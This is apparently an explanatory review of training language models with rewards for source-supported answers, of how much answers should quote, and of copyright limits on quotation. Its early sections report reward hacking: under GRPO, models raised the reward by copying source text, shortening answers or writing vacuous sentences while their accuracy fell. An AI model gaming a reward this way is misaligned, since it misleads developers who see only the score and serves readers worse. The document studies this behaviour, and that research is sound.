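The third step should also cover vacuous share, refusals and answer length, because the formula for the slope works for any class of sentences. For example, the formula gives the incentive to write vacuous sentences if $\rho$ is their share and $s_c$ is their support rate. A positive result indicates that a shortcut raises the reward, but it doesn't show which of several shortcuts training will reinforce most.

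### What training on the plain reward did

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the plain reward with GRPO, using 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth and no KL penalty. They also trained it with DPO on pairs of its own earlier answers, ranked by the same reward. They prompted the model to write a complete answer in its own words. The table shows results on ASQA test questions. Exact match is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer.

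| Qwen3.5-9B | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Answers with no authored sentence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 15.4% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 81.0% | 27.6 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 37.2% | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 24.7% | 43.8 |

Under GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers lost much of their content, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the run was successful. The answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the midpoint.

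Copying alone can't explain a reward of 98.9. At the untrained model's support rates, even an answer copied from beginning to end would score only about 95.8. The rest probably comes from length. Since the reward is a share, a model loses nothing by leaving sentences out, and a 14-word answer needs only one sentence the checker is sure to accept. The few sentences the trained model still wrote itself passed a second checker 96.1% of the time, up from 82.5% before training. The model may have learned to write more carefully, or it may have written only the easiest sentences itself.

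DPO increased copying less, but one of its two versions shows that the incentive is hard to remove from the data. In that version, the two answers in each pair differed by at most two percentage points in copy share and one sentence in length. The pairs therefore contained almost no direct preference for copying, but the copy share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. The results for authored sentences suggest that the better answer in a pair may have stayed closer to the source in ways the copy test misses, and that the model may have carried that tendency further. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation.

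Under the same GRPO training, Llama-3.1-8B learned to write short, vacuous sentences rather than copy more. Its reward rose from 87.3 to 99.8, while its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6% and its exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. Its answers averaged fewer than eight words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The checker accepts such sentences as readily as copied text. In this model's samples before training, more copying had gone with higher rewards, as it had for Qwen. The test correctly showed that the reward had a shortcut, but it wrongly predicted that copying would increase.

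The evidence is also limited because Pham and colleagues trained each of these versions once, reported them only on ASQA, and used no model above 9 billion parameters. Larger models may have less to gain from copying if they make fewer mistakes. On ASQA, the larger model had the smaller slope in both families (0.111 against 0.126 for Qwen, and 0.125 against 0.185 for Llama). But on RAGTruth, the larger Qwen model had a slightly larger slope. Nobody has published the corresponding runs for much larger models.

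Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had met the problem a year earlier with a different reward. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, they first rewarded models only for giving the correct short answer to a question about a supplied text. The trained models tended to copy spans from the text and lost their ability to write long answers. They mention this as an early experiment and give no figures. The result suggests that a reward can teach copying without a support checker, if copying is an easy way to earn the reward.

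Training on support doesn't always end this badly. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarize news articles in one sentence. The reward was a checker's log-probability that the article supported the summary, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. In the version with the weaker penalty, coverage rose from 69% to 75% and the average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 words, so both shortcuts appeared in a mild form. But human raters found 56.6% of the new summaries fully supported, up from 27.3%, and also judged them more concise and better at picking out the important points.

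The model had hardly begun to copy passages. Given the coverage, its density of 0.98 means that a typical copied word belonged to a fragment of one or two words. Several differences from the GRPO runs could explain the milder result. One is the KL penalty, though in later tests on answers from sources it limited copying in some models while refusals rose. A one-sentence summary also leaves nothing to drop, and the starting model made so many errors that it could gain a lot by writing more accurately. Roit and colleagues didn't separate these possible causes.

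### One score for every sentence in the answer

The formula shows why copying raises the reward, but training also has to turn the reward into changes in the text, which GRPO does crudely. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved that when the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, GRPO gives every token the same advantage. That advantage reflects how the whole answer compared with the average, without identifying which parts made it better or worse.

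Pham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two three-sentence answers to the same question. They call a sentence grounded if it is authored, supported and not vacuous.

| | Sentences | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | Three supported, one of them copied | 1 | +1 |
| Second answer | Two grounded, one unsupported | 2/3 | −1 |

The average reward is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training makes the copied sentence in the first answer more likely and the two grounded sentences in the second less likely, even though those two are correct and in the model's own words. The same rule also teaches the model to write less, because without its one unsupported sentence the second answer would also have scored 1, and training would not have discouraged the other two.

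To see how often this happens, Pham and colleagues worked out how GRPO would treat each of about 150,000 sentences sampled from the untrained models. GRPO makes a sentence more likely if its answer's reward is above the group's average, makes it less likely if the reward is below, and leaves its probability unchanged if the two are equal.

| Kind of sentence | Pushed up | Pushed down | Left alone | Pushed up, among those moved |
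|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% | 72.0% |
| Grounded | 50.1% | 16.3% | 33.6% | 75.5% |
| Vacuous | 40.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| Authored, unsupported | 19.7% | 75.7% | 4.6% | 20.7% |

Among the sentences that GRPO either reinforces or discourages, it reinforces 72.0% of the copied ones, only slightly less than the 75.5% of grounded ones. It also reinforces most of the vacuous ones. It leaves half of all copied sentences unchanged, often because every answer in the group has the same reward. Mishra and colleagues show that such groups contribute nothing to training, so the model learns only from questions whose answers receive different rewards.

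To explain why copying grew, it is fairer to compare copied sentences with all three authored kinds combined, because a model that writes its own sentence risks producing an unsupported one. Grounded sentences alone did slightly better than copied ones, but GRPO pushes up about 61% of all the authored sentences it moves, compared with 72% of the copied ones. This count ignores the size of each push, but the difference is in the same direction as the slope in the formula.

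DPO has the same flaw, because it also reinforces or discourages whole answers. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, measured how much this reduces factual accuracy. They labelled each sentence as correct or incorrect, then made training ignore the incorrect sentences in preferred answers and the correct ones in rejected answers. With this change, 77.5% of sentences were correct on their test questions, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO and 49.2% before training. The model that scored this test had also labelled the training data, which may inflate the result. On a separate measure, the score rose only from 23.4% with ordinary DPO to 25.6%.

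Labelling sentences as correct doesn't remove the incentive to copy, because a copied sentence is nearly always correct. When Pham and colleagues rewarded each sentence separately, and only for being supported, all four models copied more after training than before it on every dataset.

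## Decide how much the model should quote

Rewarding a model for supported answers pushes it towards copying, but this only matters if copied answers serve readers worse. Researchers have measured what readers gain and lose as answers move from quotation to free writing. Others have built systems that quote or copy on purpose, for reasons that apply only to some tasks.

### Five amounts of quotation

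Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, place search engines and chatbots at opposite ends of a scale. A search engine shows passages from web pages and leaves the reader to combine them. A chatbot combines the information itself, often without naming a source. Between and including these ends they define five operating points, according to how each sentence $u$ of an answer relates to the source quotes $Q$ that it cites:

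| Operating point | What the answer contains | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Passages from the sources and nothing else | $u$ is a quote |
| Quoted | Word-for-word quotations in quotation marks, with a few words to join them | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$, and $u$ contains each quote |
| Paraphrased | All the information in the quotes, reworded | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ |
| Entailed | No more than the quotes establish, but possibly less, or a conclusion from them | $Q \Rightarrow u$ |
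| Abstractive | Claims that follow from the quotes, and possibly others without a source | $Q \Rightarrow$ the cited claims in $u$ |

The single arrow means the quotes establish everything in the sentence. The double arrow means the sentence also keeps everything in the quotes. The quotes entail the good answer about the Velden footbridge, that nearly half of the rods had rusted. But only the single arrow applies, because the answer leaves out the date and the inspectors and replaces eleven out of twenty-four with "nearly half".

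Worledge and colleagues built one system for each point. For the quoted answers, they gave GPT-4 snippets from the sources and told it to respond with word-for-word quotations. They generated ten answers per question and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82% of the words in these answers were quoted, and each quote was 14.5 words long. GPT-4 then rewrote each quoted answer in paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions, so all the versions started from the same evidence.

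They also tested two systems that could attach citations after writing. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and then a Google tool looked for passages to support each sentence. The other was Google's Gemini app as it worked in August and September 2024.

The 480 test questions were ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require facts from several sources, and medical questions from consumers. Thirty-one paid annotators rated each answer's fluency and perceived utility from 1 to 3. High utility meant the answer was concise and seemed satisfying, not that it was correct. Then, while a timer ran, they judged whether the citations supported everything in each sentence.

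### What readers gained and lost

As answers quoted less, they became more fluent and seemed more useful, but they were less well supported and took longer to check. The shares of supported sentences below are calculated from the paper's counts of failures. The paper's headline figure for Gemini, 15.0%, is slightly lower than the one given here.

| System | Words per answer | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Citations per cited sentence |
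|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 236 | – | – |
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 43% | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 1.00 |

Worledge and colleagues report that as answers became more abstractive, perceived utility rose by up to 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. The utility figure can't be a simple comparison of average ratings, because on a scale from 1 to 3, a 200% increase would require every extractive answer to score 1 and every abstractive one to score 3. It probably comes from a rescaled score, so its direction is more informative than its size.

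These headline figures also compare systems far apart on the scale. A developer is more likely to choose between quoted and entailed answers. Entailed answers were 42% shorter, and their share of supported sentences was only five percentage points lower. Support fell steeply in the systems that could add citations after writing. For Gemini, 84% of the unsupported sentences had no citation, which may reflect how Google chose to display sources more than how freely the model wrote.

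An earlier audit suggested a harsher trade-off between citation accuracy and usefulness. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to each of four commercial services (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). Human annotators found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they belonged to. The services with more accurate citations seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. That correlation presumably compares the four services' averages, so it rests on four data points.

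Liu and colleagues suspected that copying caused both effects, because it makes citations accurate but can fill an answer with text that has little to do with the question. Worledge and colleagues, however, found that between 95% and 100% of citations were accurate at all five operating points. They attribute this to their systems choosing the quotes before writing the answer. Useful answers can therefore have accurate citations.

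The extra checking time is harder to avoid. Rewording quotations as paraphrases alone raised the time per sentence by over 40%. The trend remained when the researchers counted only properly supported sentences, so unsupported sentences didn't cause it. A reader checking a quotation only has to make sure that it isn't out of context, but with a paraphrase the reader also has to compare its meaning with the source.

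Annotators could check quotations quickly partly because their instructions told them to trust that every quotation matched its source exactly. Readers of a real system can rely on this only if software enforces it, as GopherCite's did. They also need quotation marks to see which words they don't have to check against the source. A model that copies text without marking it gives answers with the faults of quotation but without this benefit.

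Quoting saves less checking time on a whole answer than on a single sentence. Entailed answers took about as long to check as quoted ones, or longer, even though they had far fewer words. Models newer than GPT-4 probably write fewer unsupported sentences, which would narrow the gap in support. The gap in checking time may not narrow, since it depends on how fast a person can compare two texts.

### What a string of quotations leaves out

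Roughly 70% to 80% of quoted answers got the top rating for utility, depending on the kind of question. When a quoted answer fell short, the paraphrased version got the top rating in 65.4% of cases and the entailed version in 89.6%. Worledge and colleagues read a sample of the weaker quoted answers to identify their faults. An answer could have several, and the table leaves out any caused by finding or selecting the wrong passages.

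| Questions | Too long | Facts without the conclusion | Unsuitable style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 37.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Explanations for a third-grader | 43.6% | 7.7% | 71.8% |
| Facts from several sources | 62.5% | 52.5% | 0% |
| Medical questions | 80% | 8% | 0% |

The missing conclusions are the most serious loss, because quotations can't supply a statement that no source contains. One question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. One source describes Enrique Dawi as an Argentine director, another describes Reg Traviss as a British one, and neither mentions the other man. The quoted answer combined four quotations totaling 54 words, including the directors' dates of birth, but never said whether the countries were the same. The paraphrased answer reworded the same material and also left the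 question unanswered. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave the two nationalities in 22 words.

A support checker would pass all four quotations, so a reward for support doesn't register this loss.

Quotations also include whatever else the source sentence contains. When someone with diabetes asked how often to check their blood sugar, the quoted answer used nine quotations, three of them about how to operate a finger-prick device. Paraphrasing doesn't remove the extra material, since a paraphrase by definition keeps all the information. Paraphrased answers were slightly longer than quoted ones.

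Quoting causes style problems when the source was written for a different kind of reader. An answer for a third-grader about the Episcopal Church quoted the words "synodical" and "bicameral". The entailed version compared the church to a big team that makes decisions together, which a child can understand. But simplifying a text gives a model more chances to change its meaning, and this version also included the claim that the members make sure everyone agrees, which none of the four quotations supports.

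Exact quotes can also mislead. Worledge and colleagues' instructions for annotators include an answer that quotes a sentence about how lithium is extracted, followed by "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". In the source, "these uses" refers to products such as batteries and ceramics, not extraction. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) lists five ways in which summaries made of copied sentences can misrepresent a source. A pronoun may refer to the wrong thing or to nothing, a connection between sentences may be wrong or incomplete, or the selected sentences may mislead in some other way.

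Worledge and colleagues found only three inaccurate citations among 1,383 in the quoted answers, all of them quotes taken out of context. In the entailed answers they found 23 among 998, mostly because the answer was more specific than the source. Quoting is therefore safer sentence by sentence, and its main drawback is that it makes answers less useful.

### Few readers check, and short passages help those who do

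Making an answer easy to check helps less if people don't check it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references in every system tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with people hovering over about 22% of its references and clicking on 12%. Satisfaction stayed high, even with a system whose references were less accurate. Since people hovered more often than they clicked, they are more likely to read a short quote they can see without leaving the answer than a linked page.

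Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested which kind of evidence helps people find mistakes. Participants judged facts that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and on average 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. People with the paragraphs were faster than people with the full article and about as accurate. People with the explanations also saved time but missed more errors.

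The explanations were at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but a model does much the same when it gives reasons for its own mistake. Irons and colleagues also found preliminary signs that people relied too much on the model when answers were complex, and suggest showing the full document in those cases.

A passage also needs the name of its source. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI advice, participants said they used the evidence more than anything else, in 67.8% of cases. But many complained that they couldn't fully trust passages without a named source. Some found passages with statistics more credible, although those were unsourced too.

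All three studies concern evidence that people see next to an answer or behind a link. They support showing short quotes as evidence, but not filling the answer itself with source text.

### Three systems that quote or copy on purpose

The developers of these systems all see a model's own wording as a risk, but they want copying to achieve different things.

**Quote-Tuning**, from *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024), trains a model to reproduce Wikipedia sentences that it memorized during its original training, without giving it any documents. This is meant to make checking trivial, because a program can look up words that come from a trusted collection and the reader doesn't have to check them. An answer's score is the share of its 25-character strings that occur in Wikipedia. For each of 20,000 questions, the researchers sampled several answers, paired one that quoted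 more with one that quoted less, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The answers in a pair had to be similar in length. Without that rule, the trained model's answers were about 10% shorter.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting score, factual questions | 34.9% | 54.5% |
| Quoting score, explanations from ELI5 | 26.8% | 41.4% |
| Quoting score, continuing a Wikipedia passage | 25.7% | 59.2% |
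| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 46.6% | 51.5% |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 92.0% | 89.5% |

The first two rows and the TruthfulQA results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the third row is for the same model without chat training. Answers became more truthful even though the training didn't reward truth, presumably because Wikipedia is fairly reliable. They also became slightly less informative, and scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points each.

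A match of 25 characters, or about five words, doesn't verify a claim. According to Wikipedia's article on basketball's Most Valuable Player award, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar "won the award a record six times" and LeBron James won it four times. Someone could combine these into the false sentence "LeBron James won the award a record six times". Of the 21 25-character strings in that sentence, 12 occur in the article, so it scores 57%, more than the trained model's average answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotes from a few long ones, and they would prefer the long ones. Long quotes suit a lookup tool, but a reader wants evidence quotes to be short.

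**Copy-Paste**, a method by Long and colleagues, is meant to stop a model from overriding the documents it receives. They prompted a large model to answer each question in six ways, three of which copied heavily. The first put relevant source sentences in order without adding anything, the second joined them with short transitions, and the third had a writer and a reviewer revise an answer until it copied enough. Automatic filters removed answers that were unfaithful, off-topic or clumsy, and a language model compared the rest in pairs. The winners became the preferred answers for DPO.

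The trained model copied much more than a model that had only been prompted to stick to the source. In answers with written-out reasoning, its median coverage was 84%, compared with 55% for the prompted model, and its median density was 10.5, compared with 2.7.

**ACL-Verbatim** (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) relies on quotation the most, because it writes no answer at all. It is built for researchers who search a library of more than 100,000 papers on language technology. The system finds passages and highlights the parts that respond to the query. A small model with 150 million parameters does the highlighting, trained on about 21,000 examples that a larger language model labelled.

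The researchers tested the small model on 100 pairs of a query and a passage. In 53 pairs, the passage contained nothing relevant. They compared the highlighted words with those that people had marked, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The small model scored 53.6, and the best large language model scored 48.7. The small model did better because it was more likely to highlight nothing. It left 60 of the 100 passages blank, while one of the large models left only 35 blank.

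Recski and colleagues call the result hallucination-free, which is true in that the system can't invent a sentence, but it can still choose the wrong one. About 35% of the words it highlighted were outside the passages that people had marked, and it missed about 55% of the words inside them. The test is also small, with 20 artificial queries, and the researchers marked the passages themselves without measuring how well they agreed with each other.

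### Copied text is only as reliable as its source

Long and colleagues make the strongest claim for copying. They compared six models on RAGTruth and inferred that copying reduces hallucination by making a model rely on its documents. The models differ in more than how much they copy, but the human labels for individual sentences confirm that copied sentences are more faithful.

Being faithful to a source does not guarantee that an answer is reliable. RAGTruth's labels cover only whether the source supports the answer, so a false sentence copied from a bad source counts as correct. The judge that ranked answers for Copy-Paste had the same limitation, because it was instructed to assume that the source was absolutely correct.

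A short calculation shows when copying makes an answer more truthful. Suppose a source sentence is true with probability $r$, and a copied sentence keeps that probability. A sentence in the model's own words is faithful with probability $f$, and is then also true with probability $r$. If it departs from the source, it is true with probability $t$. Copying changes the chance that a sentence is true by

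$$r - \bigl[f r + (1-f)\,t\bigr] = (1-f)(r-t)$$

Suppose $f = 0.9$. Copying adds 6 percentage points with a good source and a careless model ($r = 0.95$, $t = 0.35$), but subtracts 3 with a poor source and a well-informed model ($r = 0.4$, $t = 0.7$). The gain also shrinks as models become more faithful, because $1-f$ approaches zero.

The main test of Copy-Paste is an extreme case because the passages in this part of FaithEval are false on purpose. GPT-4o scored 47.5%, about half the trained Llama model's score, which means it repeated the false claims less often. Long and colleagues take the low scores of large models as a sign that they rely too much on what they learned in training. But a reader whose search has turned up a false page might be better off with the model that is less likely to repeat it.

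The comparison with other methods isn't quite fair either. Of the 365 training examples, 241 came from FaithEval, though the researchers removed them from the test. For examples with a known answer, they also attached the dataset's expected answer to the preferred response. Without this step, performance often fell to nearly that of the untrained model. Leaving out the high-copying answers also lowered performance, so copying contributed to the gains but wasn't their only cause.

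Copy-Paste also helped when the sources were correct, which is better evidence for ordinary use. Average accuracy across two datasets and three models rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. The benefit depended on how clearly the source answered the question, because a model has nothing useful to copy if no passage states the answer. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed on what a study showed, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9% for one Llama model and from 76.8% to 84.6% for another. Where experts had first disagreed, it rose from 48.9% to 51.3% for one and fell from 46.4% to 44.9% for the other.

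A preference for copying doesn't always improve faithfulness, even by automatic measures. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) reports training a model on long scientific summaries to prefer those that copied a lot over those that copied little. Faithfulness scores didn't rise, even though they tend to rise with copying. Such summaries already copy heavily, so there may have been little to gain from more copying.

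Copying is therefore a reasonable way to preserve the content of a source that someone has vetted, such as a hospital's guidelines, but it doesn't make an unvetted web page more trustworthy. Long and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that copying can reproduce biased or incorrect material word for word.

### Match the amount of quotation to the task

How much the model should quote depends on how serious an error would be and whether the sources already contain the answer in a form the reader can use. In a survey of 200 people by Worledge and colleagues, those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, largely because they could see where the information came from. The table follows the same researchers' recommendations, with one row added for questions where the wording itself matters.

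| Task | What suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what a contract, law or dosage instruction says | Quotation | A small change in wording can change the meaning |
| Helping lawyers, doctors or researchers find and read documents | Quotation or extracts | Errors are costly, and the readers are experts who draw their own conclusions |
| Answering a question that needs several sources | Own words, entailed by the sources | No source states the conclusion |
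| Simplifying a medical record or contract for a layperson | Own words, entailed by the sources | The source's style doesn't suit the reader, but errors are costly |
| Turning a conversation with a patient into medical notes | Paraphrase or entailed text | The notes need standard terms and must keep the content |
| Brainstorming, slogans and other creative writing | Free writing | Errors cost little, and the reader wants something new |

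Simplifying a medical record is among the hardest of these tasks, because the reader needs new wording and may be unable to check it. Worledge and colleagues conclude that no operating point yet offers both high utility and easy checking in such cases, so experts still have to review the text. Putting a short evidence quote beside each important statement would at least give the reviewer something to check it against.

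One answer can also combine quotation with the model's own wording. Worledge and colleagues suggest quoting the information that most needs checking and writing the rest freely, as journalists do. A patient who asks about a discharge letter might get the diagnosis in plain language and the dose in the letter's exact words. A reward for such a system should let the model quote the dose in marked quotations without also giving it credit for copying the diagnosis.

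## Set limits on quotation for copyright

A quotation can be accurate and useful and still infringe copyright. Suppose a model answers a question about last night's council meeting in one sentence and shows a newspaper's whole 600-word report as evidence. The support checker passes the sentence because the report establishes it. But the plain reward has no term for how much of the report the system reproduced, for what purpose, or whether people who saw the answer still had a reason to visit the newspaper's website, all of which a court would consider.

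Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts it conveys. Anyone may write that nearly half the rods of the Velden footbridge had rusted, wherever they learned it, but copying a journalist's sentence about it may need a legal basis, such as an exception for quotations or a licence from the owner. A reward that favours copied sentences over ones the model writes itself therefore trains the model to use text that somebody may own, even where it could freely state the facts in its own words.

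### When the law permits a quotation

Article 10(1) of the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty with more than 180 member states, sets the international minimum. It permits quotations from a work that is already lawfully public if they are "compatible with fair practice" and their extent "does not exceed that justified by the purpose". The treaty sets no word limit. It ties length to purpose, much as the definition of over-quoting does, so quoting 54 words to prove a claim is hard to justify if 22 would prove it.

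Article 5(3)(d) of the EU's 2001 copyright directive lets member states allow quotations "for purposes such as criticism or review", on similar conditions. In two 2019 judgments, *Pelham* and *Spiegel Online*, the EU's highest court added that people who quote must connect the quoted text with something of their own, for example by using it to illustrate an assertion. An evidence quote beneath a claim in the model's own words has this connection, but an answer copied from start to finish contains no assertion for the quotation to illustrate. It is unsettled whether a claim written by a language model is enough to meet this requirement.

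US law treats quotation under fair use, a general defence in Section 107 of the Copyright Act, rather than under a separate exception. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount and importance of the part used, and the effect on the market. No factor decides a case alone, but as Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) explains, courts often concentrate on the purpose and the market effect.

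*Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1985, shows that quoting even a small share of a work can infringe copyright. *The Nation* had obtained the manuscript of former president Gerald Ford's memoirs, which ran to about 200,000 words. It printed an article of about 2,250 words, of which 300 to 400 were copied word for word from the manuscript. The magazine lost the case even though it had quoted at most 0.2% of the book. Its quotations included Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon, which the judges regarded as the heart of the book, and *Time* magazine had cancelled a deal to print excerpts and withheld $12,500. The memoirs were also unpublished, which counted heavily against *The Nation* but wouldn't apply to an ordinary web page.

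The part of the ruling about the heart of a work does apply to web pages. A model trained to find evidence looks for the passage that best answers the question, and that is often the passage people would have opened the page to read.

The US Copyright Office tells the public that no rule permits copying a particular number of words or percentage of a work. European law doesn't set a safe number of words either. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, gave its clients extracts consisting of a search term and the five words on each side of it. In 2009 the EU's highest court ruled that even an 11-word extract like this can count as reproducing part of an article, if those words express the author's own intellectual creation.

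The quoted work may also be very short. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes a September 2026 appeals court ruling on Westlaw's headnotes, which are summaries of points of law written by the legal research service's editors. The court found these short texts original enough for copyright. An evidence quote of ordinary length could contain an entire headnote.

Naming the source doesn't make an excessive quotation lawful, although both the Berne Convention and the EU directive generally require it. Credit helps mainly under open licences, which permit copying in return for it. Wikipedia, which Quote-Tuning trains a model to quote, has such a licence, which also requires adaptations to carry the same one. Most of the papers added since 2016 to the library that ACL-Verbatim searches also have an open licence. Neither system is a precedent for quoting newspapers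 at similar length.

### The extra right of European press publishers

Besides copyright, news publishers in the EU have a right under Article 15(1) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive to control how online services use their publications. This right covers whole publications and parts of them, but services may still use "individual words or very short extracts" (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Links are also exempt, and the exception for quotations still applies. The right lasts two years from the start of the year after publication, so recent news carries the most risk for a system that quotes.

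The directive doesn't define "very short". The first case about a chatbot to reach the EU's highest court, *Like Company v. Google*, depends partly on what the phrase allows.

Like Company runs several Hungarian websites and earns its money from advertising. In July 2023 one of the sites reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Later someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a special pool that measured 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres and a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures were also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

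Like Company sued Google in Budapest, alleging repeated infringement of its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. According to the law firm CMS, the company argued that Gemini had used more than very short extracts, and that a service may use at most an article's title without permission or payment. Mondaq's *CJEU To Rule On AI Chatbots And Copyright In Landmark Case* reports Google's defence that Gemini generates new text and doesn't store copies of articles, that any similarity was incidental or a hallucination, and that users could have read the original online anyway. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU's highest court, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

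### How close an answer may come to the article

On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, the court's adviser on the case, delivered an opinion. An Advocate General proposes a solution to the judges, who don't have to follow it. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) reports publishers' complaints that chatbots take their articles without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles.

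*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a proposed test under which a chatbot can infringe the right of reproduction in two ways. It can reach an article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or its answer can reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. An answer that only relates the facts is allowed.

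Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), a Finnish law firm's account of the opinion, adds several details that matter for the design of a reward:

- What is recognisable must go beyond individual words or very short extracts.
- Paraphrasing doesn't make an answer lawful if the article's expression remains recognisable.
- The system's temporary working copies of an article may lose their own legal protection if the final answer is unlawful.
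- Publishing an article without a paywall doesn't mean consenting to its reuse by chatbots.

A test that finds no verbatim copying does not rule out infringement, because a judge could easily recognise an article that a model had reworded just enough to avoid every match. Scores for near-copies come closer to the legal question, although no court has adopted one.

For the separate right of making a publication available to the public, the Advocate General would generally find an infringement if the article's expression is recognisable "systematically" in answers to users' queries about it, not just in one answer.

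The opinion also holds the provider liable, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. Hannes Snellman notes that occasional accidents are not decisive. A developer that trains a model with a reward known to favour copying, and never checks how much the model copies, would find it hard to argue that its measures were adequate.

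The dolphin summary probably passes this test. It doesn't appear to have kept the article's recognisable expression, and Google seems to have had appropriate safeguards, though the Hungarian court has to decide on the facts. The summary is a poor example of copying because it was full of invented details, and an accurate support checker would have rejected it. Inventing details is almost the opposite of copying too much, which is the risk with the quote-support reward.

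The judges have not ruled yet. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, note that the court follows most of its advisers' opinions and expect a ruling in the coming months. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE*, says the ruling will probably come in 2027.

The two sides disagree about when paraphrasing requires permission. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz argue that paraphrased summaries fall outside the press publishers' right as long as they stay within very short extracts. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) welcomes the view that rewording an article doesn't necessarily remove the need for permission. The council also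 complains that publishers can't enforce their rights if they can't find out whether and how a service has used their work.

An informal test shows why summaries are difficult. The dolphin article was 579 words long, according to Dnews' *Η πρώτη υπόθεση για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και τα πνευματικά δικαιώματα*. TechnoLlama's *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini, when asked about it, gave answers of 215 and 235 words (37% and 41% of its length), apparently without direct copying. These answers may well satisfy most readers' curiosity about the dolphins, but if they convey only facts in new words, the Advocate General's test would allow them, even if the article loses visits as a result.

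### American lawsuits over retrieved articles

In the United States, publishers have sued over longer and more literal outputs. In February 2025, Advance Local Media, Condé Nast and other publishers filed a case against Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. They alleged that its system reproduced articles in full or in long excerpts, and wrote "substitutive summaries" detailed enough to replace the originals. They also alleged that it attributed invented text to their publications.

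Cohere asked the court to dismiss several claims, including the one about summaries. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused, because the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries took their expression as well as their facts. Her ruling lets the claim proceed but does not decide whether it is right. Weld (2026) reports in *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* that the parties were still exchanging evidence in June 2026, when a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their policies on using AI in their newsrooms.

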